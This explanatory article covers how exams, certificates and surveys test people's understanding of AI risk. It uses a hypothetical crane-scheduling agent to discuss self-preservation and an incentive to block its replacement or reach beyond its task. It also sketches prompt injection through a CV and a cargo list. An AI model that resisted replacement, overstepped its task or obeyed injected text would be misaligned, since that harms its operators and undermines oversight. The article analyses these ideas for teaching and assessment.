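# How to Test Whether People Understand AI Risk: Exams, Written Reports and Benchmark-Style Tests

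## What would count as understanding AI risk, and how could a test show it?

AI risk is the potential for AI systems to cause serious harm through misuse, accidents or the pursuit of goals that nobody intended. Fellowships, university courses, certificate bodies and employers now test whether people can reason about it. The skills they test include safety reasoning, which is working out how a system could cause harm without an attacker and what would prevent it, and security reasoning, which is working out how an intelligent adversary could make the system fail. Many good engineers lack the habit of mind that security reasoning requires. Both skills are hard to test because people can quickly learn the subject's vocabulary without learning to reason about it, and because experts still dispute several of its central claims.

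### Four questions about one idea

Instrumental convergence is one of those disputed claims. It holds that AI systems with many different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of it in 2012, and many arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic lean on it. An examiner could ask four things about it:

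1. What is instrumental convergence?
2. Why might it be true?
3. A port uses an AI agent to schedule its cranes. The agent's goal is to get ships out as early as possible. On Friday the engineers will replace it with a new agent that also tries to save fuel. Does instrumental convergence give them anything to look out for before Friday, and what else would they need to know about the agent?
4. "Power helps with almost any goal. So advanced AI systems will probably seek power. So they will probably take it from humanity." Which step is weakest?

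Suppose a candidate memorised one paragraph the night before the test. The paragraph contains a definition, a list of the usual means (survival, resources, information) and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

The paragraph earns full marks for defining instrumental convergence. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) explains the idea roughly as the claim that certain goals are useful for achieving a very wide range of further goals. Anyone who can repeat that sentence can answer a question that asks for the definition.

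It does nearly as well on the second question, because the coffee remark already contains the reason. A machine that is off can neither fetch coffee nor make paperclips, so staying on helps with both. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the reasoning in two lines that a diligent candidate can also memorise: for a wide range of goals and situations, an agent raises its chances of success by preserving itself, so agents with those goals are likely to pursue self-preservation.

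The paragraph is less help with the crane question. "It will want to survive" is a reasonable first answer, but a better one depends on what will replace the agent. Tarsney explains the principle with a different example: if someone changes a paperclip maximiser into a paperclip minimiser, the world will probably end up with fewer paperclips, so the maximiser has a reason to prevent the change. Friday's replacement is likewise worse for the crane agent's present goal, since some ships will wait while the cranes save fuel. A good candidate would say so and then ask what determines whether this matters, such as whether the agent plans beyond Friday, has any information about the replacement, or can send messages or alter files outside the crane schedule. If the agent treats each day's schedule as a separate task and has no stake in the next day's, most of the incentive disappears. Examiners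 call this a transfer question because the candidate must apply a learned idea to a case they have not seen.

The fourth question tests something different. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides Bostrom's thesis into claims of increasing strength. One is that certain means would raise the chances of reaching many goals. A stronger one is that intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. The stronger claim does not follow from the weaker one alone, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad with many of his, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. *Revisiting the shutdown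 problem* finds the same gap in the case of survival, since staying on may serve one of an agent's goals and conflict with another, such as respect for what people want. Even *The Veto Variable* (2026), which builds on instrumental convergence, concedes that a direction without a magnitude yields "an incentive, not a prediction."

A candidate could therefore do well by challenging either inference marked by "so" in the quoted argument. They would also earn credit for giving Tarsney's proof that we often cannot rank an agent's options by how much power they give without already knowing something about its final goals. Tarsney still thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

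A candidate whose course assigned Thorstad can answer the fourth question from memory too, including the bank robbery. How much understanding a question tests depends on what the candidate has already read. The crane question has the same problem once it appears in a study guide. To test whether candidates can find flaws in an argument, an examiner has to write a new argument with a flaw in it.

### Passwords and abilities

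Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk and human reasoning, described the habit that the definition question rewards. In *Guessing the Teacher's Password* (2007), he imagines a teacher asking a class why a metal plate next to a radiator feels warmer on the side facing away from the heat. A student remembers that the class has been studying conduction, convection and radiant heat, and tries "maybe because of heat conduction?" But conduction should make the near side warmer. A student who was using the idea would notice the conflict and perhaps measure something. The student who offers the phrase is guessing which words the teacher wants. Yudkowsky calls such a phrase a password because it doesn't change what the student expects to observe, as an explanation must.

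A student can repeat the term "instrumental convergence" without understanding it. Asked why the crane agent requested access to the port's email system, the student may answer "instrumental convergence." If the student would accept the same answer for why the agent gave up access it already had, the answer doesn't explain either action.

The comparison with physics is limited because nobody can yet check most claims about what far more powerful AI systems would do, whereas anyone can hold a thermometer to a metal plate. A grader therefore often can't mark a candidate's expectations against the outcome. The grader can still mark whether the expectations follow from the stated assumptions and whether they change when an assumption changes. For example, they should change when the crane agent's plans stop at midnight.

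Philosophers have tried to say more exactly what the password-guesser lacks. Alison Hills's paper *Understanding Why* proposes six abilities, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists in its article *Understanding in Epistemology*. For example, an agent with a task has an incentive to avoid shutdown because it can't finish the task if it is off. Someone who understands why can follow another person's explanation of this and explain it in their own words. They can draw the conclusion when given the reason, and supply the reason when given the conclusion. They can also do these last two things for a similar fact with a similar reason, such as the crane agent's incentive to block its replacement.

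On the plainest reading of Hills, a person who lacks any one of the six abilities does not understand. The memorised paragraph lets a candidate get from the original fact to its reason and from the reason back to the fact, and with a little rephrasing it will pass for the candidate's own words. But it contains no similar case, which is why transfer questions, which ask about one, matter so much in any test of understanding. Finding the flaw in an argument is not on the list, but Hills allows that some cases call for further abilities, and a subject as contested as AI risk looks like one of them.

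The Encyclopedia cites two philosophers who oppose her account. Paulina Sliwa holds that knowing the relevant proposition is enough for understanding. Christoph Kelp imagines a being that knows everything, and so presumably understands everything, but never draws an inference. An examiner can probably set this dispute aside, because on either view a candidate can only show understanding by doing something.

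Memory still matters alongside these abilities. The Encyclopedia observes that it is much easier to picture a student who has memorised many facts and understands little than one who understands plenty and knows hardly anything. Some candidates who have never met the idea of instrumental convergence may reinvent it when faced with the cranes, but most won't.

### Understanding without agreeing, and the reverse

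Recall is the ability to produce the words, and understanding is the ability to do the things on Hills's list. Agreement is believing the conclusion, and concern is caring about it enough to be worried or to act. People often don't distinguish between these four when they say that someone "gets" AI risk.

Thorstad plainly understands the argument from power-seeking. He lays out its premises, reviews the leading defences of instrumental convergence, and concludes that none of them establishes a version strong enough to support the argument. Tarsney partly defends one premise of the same argument but says he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves. A test that marked either of them down for lack of conviction would be testing agreement rather than understanding.

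People can also agree that AI risk is serious without understanding it. Leading AI researchers have signed public statements calling for more attention to the risk of extinction or comparable disaster. A person who trusts them may reasonably believe the risk is serious, much as most people believe in plate tectonics, but still be unable to explain it. Concern is separate from both agreement and understanding. One person may believe the danger is real but think dealing with it is someone else's job, while another may be frightened by a film without understanding the risk. A survey that asks AI researchers whether they have heard of a term measures only familiarity with the term, not understanding, agreement or concern.

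Hills holds that you cannot understand why something is so if it isn't so. If AI systems will not in fact seek power over people, then strictly nobody understands why they will, however well they know the literature. But the Encyclopedia also describes what the philosopher Stephen Grimm calls subjective understanding, which is a grasp of how a set of claims fit together, whether or not they are true. Some philosophers doubt that this counts as understanding, but it is the fairer thing to test when claims are contested, because a believer and a sceptic can both have it, and the examiner can write the mark scheme without first deciding whether the claims are true.

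### The formats and who uses them

Three kinds of test are common. A graded essay is a written argument that one or more readers mark, with no further exchange with the writer. The readers often use a rubric, which lists what to look for and how many points each element earns. A critiqued report is either a plan or analysis that critics examine for flaws, or a candidate's written criticism of someone else's plan or analysis. A benchmark-style test is a fixed set of questions with an agreed answer key. Everyone is scored the same way, so their results can be compared.

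Universities use all of these or something close to them. Law students in a Stanford University course on AI governance were graded on a research paper of at least 25 pages. In Princeton University's *AI Safety & Alignment* (2025), students wrote short responses to papers, which the instructors judged on "original analysis beyond summary," and took turns as critics and proponents of a paper in front of the class. Critics who found the experiments unconvincing had to say which experiments were missing. UC San Diego's *Safety in Generative AI* (2025) gave a quarter of the grade to a final quiz. Certificate bodies tend to use fixed questions. *Introducing TAISE* (Theimer, 2025) describes a certificate from Northeastern University and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Its exam has 60 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 80%. Employers see such certificates on CVs and may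 also give candidates a sample of the work to do.

Research fellowships mix the formats. Of these, MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) has the most published detail about its selection. It pairs people who want to do AI safety research with experienced mentors, many from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for a 12-week programme based mainly in Berkeley and London. It also takes people who want to work on policy or biosecurity, or to found organisations. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round, which had room for 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

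For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS asked applicants for two long written answers and gave them a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning, which are not specific to AI. Applicants who advanced on the empirical track then took one or two standardised assessments, of research taste and of technical skill, with three to five hours for the coding. Mentors reviewed the remaining applicants and often set their own interviews and work tests. A kind of testing continues after admission. According to *Applying to MATS*, fellows have had to write a research plan or project proposal and then present a poster at a symposium. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, so its choices have some influence on who enters the field.

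### Reliability, validity and two useful numbers

Reliability is how consistent a score would be across different graders, days and sets of questions. If one grader gives an answer about the cranes 8 out of 10 and another gives it 4, the marking is unreliable, whatever score the answer deserves.

Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended ability. A quiz that asks people to match twenty safety terms to their definitions could be almost perfectly reliable, but we would need separate evidence that high scorers can judge an unfamiliar system, such as a finding that they also do better on new cases like the cranes.

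Rank correlation measures, on a scale from -1 to 1, how closely two orderings of the same people agree. If one grader ranks five candidates Ana, Ben, Chi, Dev, Eve, and another ranks them Ben, Ana, Chi, Eve, Dev, four people have moved by one place each. The usual formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the number of places a person moves and n is the number of people. Here it gives 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical orderings give 1, exactly reversed ones give -1, and 0 means no relation.

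*Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, from the MATS fellowship, describes asking applicants to rank AI risks and scoring each list from 0 to 100 on how well it matched a reference ranking. MATS wanted to know whether people were working on AI safety for the right reasons. The score may have some use for that, but it would be a poor measure of understanding. Applicants who understood every risk would lose points if they weighed the risks differently from the reference, and simply learning the reference ranking would raise an applicant's score.

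AUC, short for "area under the curve," is the chance that a randomly chosen successful candidate scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Coin-flipping would give an AUC of 0.5. Suppose two people who later succeeded had scored 9 and 6, and three who did not had scored 7, 5 and 4. Pairing each successful candidate with each unsuccessful one gives six pairs. The successful candidate scored higher in five of them (all except 6 against 7), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

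MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* shows how a score's measured accuracy depends on which applicants are counted. It defined success as being on at least one mentor group's ranked list. MATS's composite application score had an AUC of 0.82 across all applicants, but 0.68 among those who reached the final stage. MATS attributes most of the apparent validity in the higher figure to its own earlier cut, because applicants it had already rejected could not be ranked by a mentor. The lower figure is a better guide to how well the score separates strong finalists from weaker ones.

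### What the test is for

How reliable a test must be depends on how someone plans to use the result. Yudkowsky distinguished between such uses in *3 Levels of Rationality Verification* (2009), an essay about training people to reason better, and his distinctions apply to AI risk with little adjustment.

The least demanding purpose is to keep a school honest, which he calls the reputational level. His example is a martial arts master who occasionally fights masters from other schools. Schools that never do this can end up competing on charisma and good stories. A course on AI risk could similarly send its graduates' analyses to independent outside critics. This wouldn't give anyone a precise score, but it would make it hard for the teachers to keep fooling themselves.

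The next level, which Yudkowsky calls experimental, is finding out which of two training methods works better by giving one to 100 students and the other to another 100, then comparing the results. This requires a standard measurement that works on ordinary students. The most demanding level, the organisational one, is certifying a particular person who has a reason to cheat. Colleges, employers and fellowships all need this.

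A test can be accurate enough to compare teaching methods but too noisy to certify individuals. In a hypothetical test marked out of 100, students' true levels have a standard deviation of 10 points, meaning that a typical student is about 10 points from the average, and luck on the day adds an error of the same size to each score. With 100 students assigned at random to each method, chance typically moves the gap between the two group averages by only about 2 points, because lucky and unlucky scores largely cancel. A method that really adds 5 points will therefore usually show up. When the same test is used to certify one person, there are no other scores to average out that person's luck. If the pass mark is 70, someone whose true level is 75 will fail about three times in ten, and someone whose true level is 65 will pass about as often.

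Gaming a test means raising one's score without gaining the ability that the test is supposed to measure. It is a separate problem that averaging doesn't correct, because it pushes scores in one direction instead of scattering them. Yudkowsky gives the example of happiness research, where asking people to rate how good they feel is a useful measure across a hundred respondents. If a hedge fund began to hire based on the answer, every applicant would claim to feel wonderful. MATS saw a version of this when applicants it flagged for misusing AI on one of its assessments had high scores. Gaming can also spoil a comparison of training methods if one of the methods consists of drilling the answers.

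Yudkowsky thought it obvious that the institutions that teach a skill should not also certify it, since a college that grants degrees has reasons not to fail its students. Not everyone in AI safety follows this rule. The Cloud Security Alliance, for example, sells its exam only in a bundle with its own course.

The instrumental convergence questions show how these pressures conflict. A definition question produces very little noise, because graders will nearly always agree on the mark, but a candidate can prepare for it in a minute. The crane question is harder to prepare for, but two graders may well disagree about a good answer, and a candidate who happens to know about ports may have an advantage. A handful of such questions and a few hundred students would probably be enough to compare two courses. Certifying one person requires more questions to reduce the noise. If the errors are independent,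 averaging four questions halves the error of one, and averaging sixteen cuts it to a quarter. Using sixteen questions also means writing sixteen new cases for each sitting.

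## What do professional certificates in AI safety and security test, and who requires them?

Professional certificates in AI safety, security and governance mostly test whether candidates know the terms, laws and controls that organisations use to manage their own AI systems. Professional bodies use exams of 60 to 100 multiple-choice questions, which a computer can mark, because certifying one person takes many questions, and sixteen cases like the crane agent would take hours to answer and even longer to grade. An employer may ask for a certificate, but the European Union's AI Act does not require one, although it obliges companies to support their staff's AI training.

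### How a professional body makes an exam

Writing a certificate exam usually starts with a job analysis, a study of what people in the job do, how often, and what goes wrong when they do it badly. ISACA, an association for IT auditors, security managers and risk specialists, publishes the tasks its exams are meant to cover. Its *What is covered on the AAISM exam?* lists 22 for people who manage the security of AI systems, including assessing threats, checking vendors' products and planning for disaster recovery. Examiners group such tasks into topics and weight each topic. The AAISM exam gives 31% to governance, 31% to risk management and 38% to technologies and controls, or about 28, 28 and 34 of the 90 questions.

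Experts then write the questions. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) runs the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certification. IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook 2023* (2024) describes a standard question as having one correct or best answer and three plausible wrong ones. The wrong answers are hard to write because if nobody would choose one of them, the question effectively has only three options. IAPP sells a training course as well as the exam, but it had separate groups of experts develop them, which partly addresses Yudkowsky's worry about schools that certify their own students.

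Examiners need to try out new questions before counting them toward the score. Only 85 of AIGP's 100 questions are scored. Examiners can use the unscored ones to learn how hard each question is and whether candidates who do well on the rest of the exam tend to get it right. If the best candidates keep choosing an answer that isn't in the key, the question is probably ambiguous or the key is wrong.

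The last step is setting the pass mark. In a common method, named after the psychologist William Angoff, each judge estimates the chance that a barely competent candidate would answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the average estimate multiplied by the number of questions, so an average of 0.7 on a 60-question exam gives a pass mark of 42. IAPP says only that an exam development board and statistical analysis determine the number of correct answers required. It then converts that number to a score of 300 on a scale from 100 to 500.

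Scaling scores can make results from easier and harder versions of an exam comparable. *What Is the AAISM Passing Score?*, by the training company Destination Certification, gives this as ISACA's reason for scaling. Because the scores are scaled, ISACA's pass mark of 450 out of 800 doesn't mean that a candidate must answer 56% of the questions correctly.

### Five exams compared

Candidates can take the Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) exam at home, unsupervised and with the study guide open. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate* page sets no prerequisites, and Theimer notes that the $795 price includes two attempts. The Alliance's digital badge for people who pass lists the certificate's level as "Foundational," despite the word "Expert" in its name.

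ISACA's Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) has much stricter entry requirements. According to ISACA's *How do I become AAISM certified?*, candidates must already hold CISM or CISSP, two established security certifications, and ISACA may cancel the score of anyone it catches cheating. ISACA launched a related exam, Advanced in AI Risk (AAIR), on 15 April 2026. The preparation site Open Exam Prep lists the same time limit and pass mark for AAIR as Training Camp's *What is AAISM* gives for AAISM. KBI.Media's *As AI Adoption Outpaces Controls, ISACA Launches Advanced in AI Risk Certification* reports that AAIR applicants need experience in IT risk or advisory work and must already hold one of 25 other certifications.

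The Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP), best known for certifying financial risk managers, offers a Risk and AI (RAI) certificate. Candidates may not bring books or notes, according to GARP's *RAI FAQs*, and those who take the exam at home must photograph their desks for a proctor to inspect. GARP's *RAI Program and Exam* describes the result as pass or fail and gives no pass mark. IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) describes the current format of the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) exam.

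| Exam | Issuer | Multiple-choice questions | Time | Pass mark | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAISE | Cloud Security Alliance and Northeastern University | 60 | 2 hours | 80% (48 correct) | None; open book |
| AAISM | ISACA | 90 | 2.5 hours | 450 out of 800, scaled | Test centre or online proctor |
| AAIR | ISACA | 90 | 2.5 hours | 450 out of 800, scaled | Test centre or online proctor |
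| AIGP | IAPP | 100 | 3 hours | 300 on a scale of 100 to 500 | Test centre or online proctor |
| RAI | GARP | 80 | 4 hours | Not published | Test centre or online proctor; no books or notes |

The issuers also differ in what they expect of people after they pass. AAISM holders need 30 credits of continuing education over three years, according to Training Camp, and IAPP asks for 20 credits in each two-year term. GARP encourages ten credits a year but requires none. It also tells people who pass not to call themselves "RAI-certified," because RAI is a certificate, not a certification. Usually, a certificate records what someone once learned or passed, while a certification lapses if the holder doesn't maintain it. Because AI changes quickly, employers should probably check the date on either one.

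### How much of the syllabus concerns severe risks

Each of these syllabuses contains very little that is explicitly about AI systems causing a catastrophe or escaping human control. GARP's comes closest. The Japanese edition of its study guide, *2026 年 RAI の学習ガイドと学習目標* (2026), mentions existential risk in the description of a module on risks, which carries 15–25% of the marks. None of the module's ten learning objectives mentions it, and four of them concern fairness and bias. The nearest objective is to describe global challenges and risks related to AI. It would get one or two of the exam's 80 questions if the examiners spread the module's questions evenly over its objectives.

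Loss of control and catastrophe don't appear in TAISE's module titles, AAIR's task list or the 13 headings of AIGP's syllabus. TAISE, which has "safety" in its name, draws six questions from each of ten modules. Safety shares one of those modules, "Introduction to AI Security and Safety," with security. In AAISM, "trust and safety" shares one of 13 subtopics with privacy and ethics, and it comes up in one of the 22 tasks. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIR exam?* lists 23 tasks for the risk exam, including assessing human oversight at critical decision points, which is relevant to keeping control of an AI system.

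A bank's compliance officer is far more likely to encounter a biased lending model or a careless vendor than an AI system that resists shutdown, and a job analysis of compliance officers will reflect that. This focus is reasonable for the people who take these exams. But someone could probably pass all five and still have nothing useful to say about the crane agent's reasons to block its replacement, so an employer who wants that ability has to test for it separately.

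### Two sample questions

A prompt injection attack places instructions in text that an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page. ISACA's *Free AAIR Practice Quiz* includes a question on which risk from such an attack on a generative AI model is the most significant. The options are service disruption, biased decision making, model drift and training data leakage.

ISACA favours the answer "biased decision making", explaining that an attacker can change the model's output, which might bias its decisions or make it reveal confidential material. This answer fits well when, for example, a company uses a model to screen job applications and an applicant hides the words "rate this candidate highly" in a CV.

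It fits others badly, because the worst result of an attack depends on what the system can do. If someone hides an instruction in a ship's cargo list that makes the crane agent cancel Friday's jobs, service disruption is clearly the most serious of the four. Revealing secrets, which ISACA's explanation includes, isn't a form of bias either. A candidate who thinks about particular systems may therefore lose the mark, while one who has learned that prompt injection "alters outputs" and looks for the nearest match gets it. Telling candidates what the system does would fix most of this.

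The last question in ISACA's *Free AAISM Practice Quiz* has a clear answer but is easy to guess. It is about the primary purpose of adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately manipulated inputs so that it learns to handle them correctly. The answer marked correct is that the training makes models more resilient to potential attacks. A candidate who has never heard of the technique but knows what an adversary is can rule out two of the other three options, because neither mentions attacks.

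A better question, which could still be multiple choice, would describe a team that has trained an image classifier to recognize road signs even when they have stickers on them. It would ask whether the team can now expect the classifier to work when an attacker shines a laser at the signs. The candidate would have to know that resistance to one attack may not carry over to another.

### What guessing and leaked questions do to a pass mark

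IAPP deducts nothing for a wrong answer, so an AIGP candidate loses nothing by guessing. On a hypothetical exam with 60 four-option questions and a pass mark of 42 (70%), a candidate who knows *k* answers and guesses the rest at random can expect a score of *k* + (60 − *k*)/4. A candidate who knows only 36 answers (60%) can therefore expect to score 36 + 6 = 42. The chance of getting at least the six correct guesses needed to pass is about 58%, and the chance of passing at least once in two attempts with fresh questions is about 82%.

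A higher pass mark leaves less room for guessing. By the same reasoning, a TAISE candidate needs to know 44 of the 60 answers (73%) to expect to reach the pass mark of 48. The examination institute EXIN requires 26 out of 40 on its closed-book AI security exam, so a candidate who knows 22 answers can expect to pass.

Few candidates guess purely at random. If the candidate in the hypothetical exam can rule out two options on every question they don't know, each guess has an even chance, and knowing 24 answers is enough. Guessing succeeds much less often on questions with several correct answers. One sample question in the IAPP study guide requires candidates to choose three of five options, with no credit for a partly correct choice. There are ten possible combinations, so a blind guess succeeds one time in ten.

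Leaked questions do more damage. Suppose a candidate has memorised the answers to 20 leaked questions out of the 60. They need 22 marks from the other 40, and knowing 16 of those answers is enough, because guessing the remaining 24 adds six marks on average. The leak lowers the knowledge needed from 60% of the material to 40%. Without it, someone who knew 40% of the answers could expect to score 33 and would pass about once in a thousand attempts, but with it they would pass more than half the time.

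Each leaked question a candidate memorises is one fewer they must answer from knowledge. A candidate who has memorised 30 needs to know only six of the other 30 to pass, and one who has memorised 36 can pass without knowing any of the material.

### Defences against leaks

A larger question bank makes each leaked question less useful. The Professional Risk Managers' International Association (PRMIA) draws the questions for its AI exam at random from a database, according to *Attaining the AI Risk Management Certificate*. If the hypothetical exam drew its 60 questions from a bank of 600, someone who had memorised 20 leaked questions would expect to see two of them and would need to know 34 of the other 58 answers (59%), so the leak would hardly help. But if ten people each remembered 20 different questions and shared them, a buyer of the whole set would again expect to see 20. A large bank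 is also slow to build, because an exam that tries out 15 new questions in each version needs 40 versions to test 600.

Changing exam questions regularly limits how long leaked questions stay useful. IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates* explains that different versions of its exams share only some questions, so a candidate who has seen one version will meet some new questions on the next. GARP offers the exam for its *RAI Certificate* only in April and October, which gives examiners months to replace questions between sittings. Early candidates in each sitting could still share questions with later ones.

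Examiners can also look for signs of leaks in candidates' answers. If half of candidates used to get a question right and 80% suddenly do, it has probably leaked. Examiners can then compare each candidate's scores on the leaked questions and the rest. The candidate who memorised 20 leaked questions will get all of them right but only about 22 of the other 40. An honest candidate with a 70% chance on each question would get all 20 right only about once in 1,250 exams. But among 5,000 such candidates, about four would still get all 20 right, so an examiner should have other evidence before cancelling a score. This comparison requires the examiner to know which questions have leaked.

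A proctor can stop candidates from looking up answers or asking a friend or an AI model for them, but can't stop them from memorising answers beforehand or remembering the questions to share later. TAISE has no proctor, so a pass shows at most that the candidate could obtain 48 correct answers in two hours.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well any of these measures work. The issuers tell candidates about rules and penalties, but not how many questions have leaked or how many scores they have cancelled. Open Exam Prep notes that ISACA doesn't publish AAIR's pass rate either. An issuer could provide some evidence without revealing exam content by publishing how much better candidates do on old questions than on new ones of similar difficulty.

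These defences don't affect legitimate coaching. ISACA sells AAISM candidates a database of more than 200 practice questions with explanations. IAPP promises in its *Certification FAQs* that nothing outside the published syllabus will appear on its exams. That is fair to candidates, but it means examiners who want to surprise them must use new cases rather than new topics.

### What the law requires

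Article 4 of the EU's AI Act contains a general duty to train staff. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* describes the original duty as requiring organisations to ensure adequate AI competence among their staff and others who used the systems on their behalf. A proposal in November 2025 would have replaced the duty with encouragement. Parliament instead voted 569 to 45 for amendments that included a duty to help improve AI literacy, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The final law is a compromise. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

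The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* quotes the amended article, which requires companies that provide AI systems or use them in their work to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate the systems for them. The measures must suit people's existing knowledge and the setting in which they use AI, but companies need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

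The Bundesnetzagentur states that the law requires neither standardised training nor outside certification, so an internal workshop may be enough and nobody has to sit an exam. It advises companies to keep records of what they did, because if poor AI literacy leads to harm, a lack of training could count as a breach of their duty of care. Either a certificate or a workshop attendance list would be such a record.

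Governments can also create demand for certificates as employers. The US Defense Department sets the qualifications for its cyber jobs through its 8140 scheme. Training Camp reports that the scheme does not include AAISM, and *The Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional Certification Explained*, also from Training Camp, reports the same for AIGP.

As of December 2026, no country appears to make AI researchers pass an exam or hold a personal licence.

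### Should AI researchers need a licence?

Many countries license doctors, pilots and the engineers who approve bridges, usually because the public can't judge their competence and suffers when they lack it. The same is true of people who build powerful AI systems. A licence also gives its holder something to lose, so an engineer whose manager wants to skip a safety test can reply that approving the system would end their career. Current AI certificates give little such support. The three grounds for revocation in the IAPP handbook all concern unpaid fees or missing education credits, although ISACA requires AAISM holders to follow a code of professional ethics.

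A licensing exam would be hard to mark, partly because AI researchers still dispute whether advanced systems would seek power, whereas engineers largely agree about why bridges fall down. An exam that counted one side's view as correct would test agreement with that view and could keep out well-informed sceptics such as Thorstad. Examiners could confine themselves to less disputed subjects, such as how to secure a model or report an incident. That would make the exam fairer, but it would cover less about the dangers that made people want a licence.

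Ignorance also may not be the main problem. A researcher can understand a risk and still work on a dangerous system because the company has decided to build it. Rules for the company, or a review before release, address that decision directly.

In the noisy test described earlier, someone five points above the pass mark failed three times in ten. If that test were a certificate exam, they would lose some money and be embarrassed, but if it were a licence exam, they would be barred from their work. Higher stakes would also make leaked questions more valuable. A legislature would also have to define "AI researcher", which is hard. A broad definition might require a licence for a biologist who trains a small model on protein data, while a narrow one might exempt a manager who decides to release a dangerous model.

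The case for licensing is stronger if it covers only the people who approve the release of the most powerful systems. Their task is easy to identify, and there are few enough of them that examiners could give each candidate long cases and several human graders. None of the five current exams would be suitable, because the reason to license these people is the risk of catastrophe, which the exams barely cover.

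## Do standard question sets measure understanding or vocabulary?

Most standard question sets about AI measure whether people know its terms and basic facts. The same format can test understanding, but such questions are harder to write, and the AI tests that researchers have checked most carefully have few or no questions about severe risk. The difference between knowing terms and understanding also matters outside certification. A 2025 survey only asked AI experts how well they knew certain terms, but some readers have concluded from it that experts disagree about the danger partly because many of them don't know the arguments.

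### Field's survey of AI experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed people who build or study AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, along with about 100 PhD students and 20 LinkedIn contacts. About one in ten (111) replied. Two thirds of them were academics, and only seven or eight seem to have been safety researchers, most of them from ERA:AI, the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work.

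Field asked people how familiar they were with four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning, on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well." The safety terms included scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, and coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

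| Term | Knew it well or fairly well | Knew a little | Had only heard of it, or never had |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 47% | 20% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 19% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 16% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 15% | 77% |

In Field's results, 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. His abstract gives this figure as the share who "had heard of" it, but that share was at least 37%, even without counting those who chose "Heard of it."

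Respondents also rated nine statements, and 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the abstract gives 78%). Field found that the answers tended to go together and describes two outlooks. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can turn them off if they misbehave, and that others overstate the risks. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent tend to think that it will develop a drive for self-preservation and that researchers should be concerned. Many people mix the two. Since 43% thought the risks were overstated and 77% wanted researchers to be concerned, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements.

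People with the "tool" outlook knew the safety terms less well. Respondents who said they knew "instrumental convergence" better tended to agree less that people overstate the risks (a correlation of -0.23). Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites him for the firmer claim that experts' disagreement "follows partly from" their different exposure to safety ideas.

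### Does unfamiliarity explain the lack of concern?

Differences in familiarity may explain some of the variation in answers, but the survey can't show how much. The correlation of -0.23 is weak, since familiarity statistically accounts for only about 5% of the variation (0.23 squared).

The few safety researchers in the sample could account for the whole correlation. They were about 9% of the sample, and their average agreement that people overstate the risks was about 1.4 standard deviations below everyone else's. If they were also two standard deviations more familiar with the term, which is a guess, the correlation across the whole sample would be about -0.23 (0.09 × 0.91 × 1.4 × 2), even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the other 91%.

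The influence could also run the other way. People who already worry about AI are more likely to apply for a safety fellowship, read the literature and pick up its vocabulary. In a related experiment, Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages, including a summary of alignment fears by Stuart Russell and, for comparison, a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, and the differences between passages were not statistically significant. But reading for under five minutes is a weak test of the effect of familiarity, especially with fewer than 90 remaining respondents divided among four passages.

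Knowing a term is also different from having the idea. Empirical risk minimisation, one of Field's machine learning terms, means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data, which is roughly what many machine learning engineers do in their daily work. Yet 43% of these experts had at most heard of it. Similarly, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, but only 37% knew even a little about "instrumental convergence." At least 14% therefore accepted something close to the idea's conclusion without knowing even a little about the term. That doesn't show they understood the idea, since they may have got the conclusion from a film.

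A better survey would describe the crane agent without naming the idea, ask what incentives it has, and ask about the term separately. It could also include a made-up term, such as "lateral convergence," to see how many people claim to know things they don't. If sceptics did as well as worried researchers on the crane question, ignorance of the idea could not explain their scepticism. This is worth checking because, as O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) point out in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, scientists and policymakers have often blamed public mistrust of new technologies on ignorance, and social research has found this explanation flawed.

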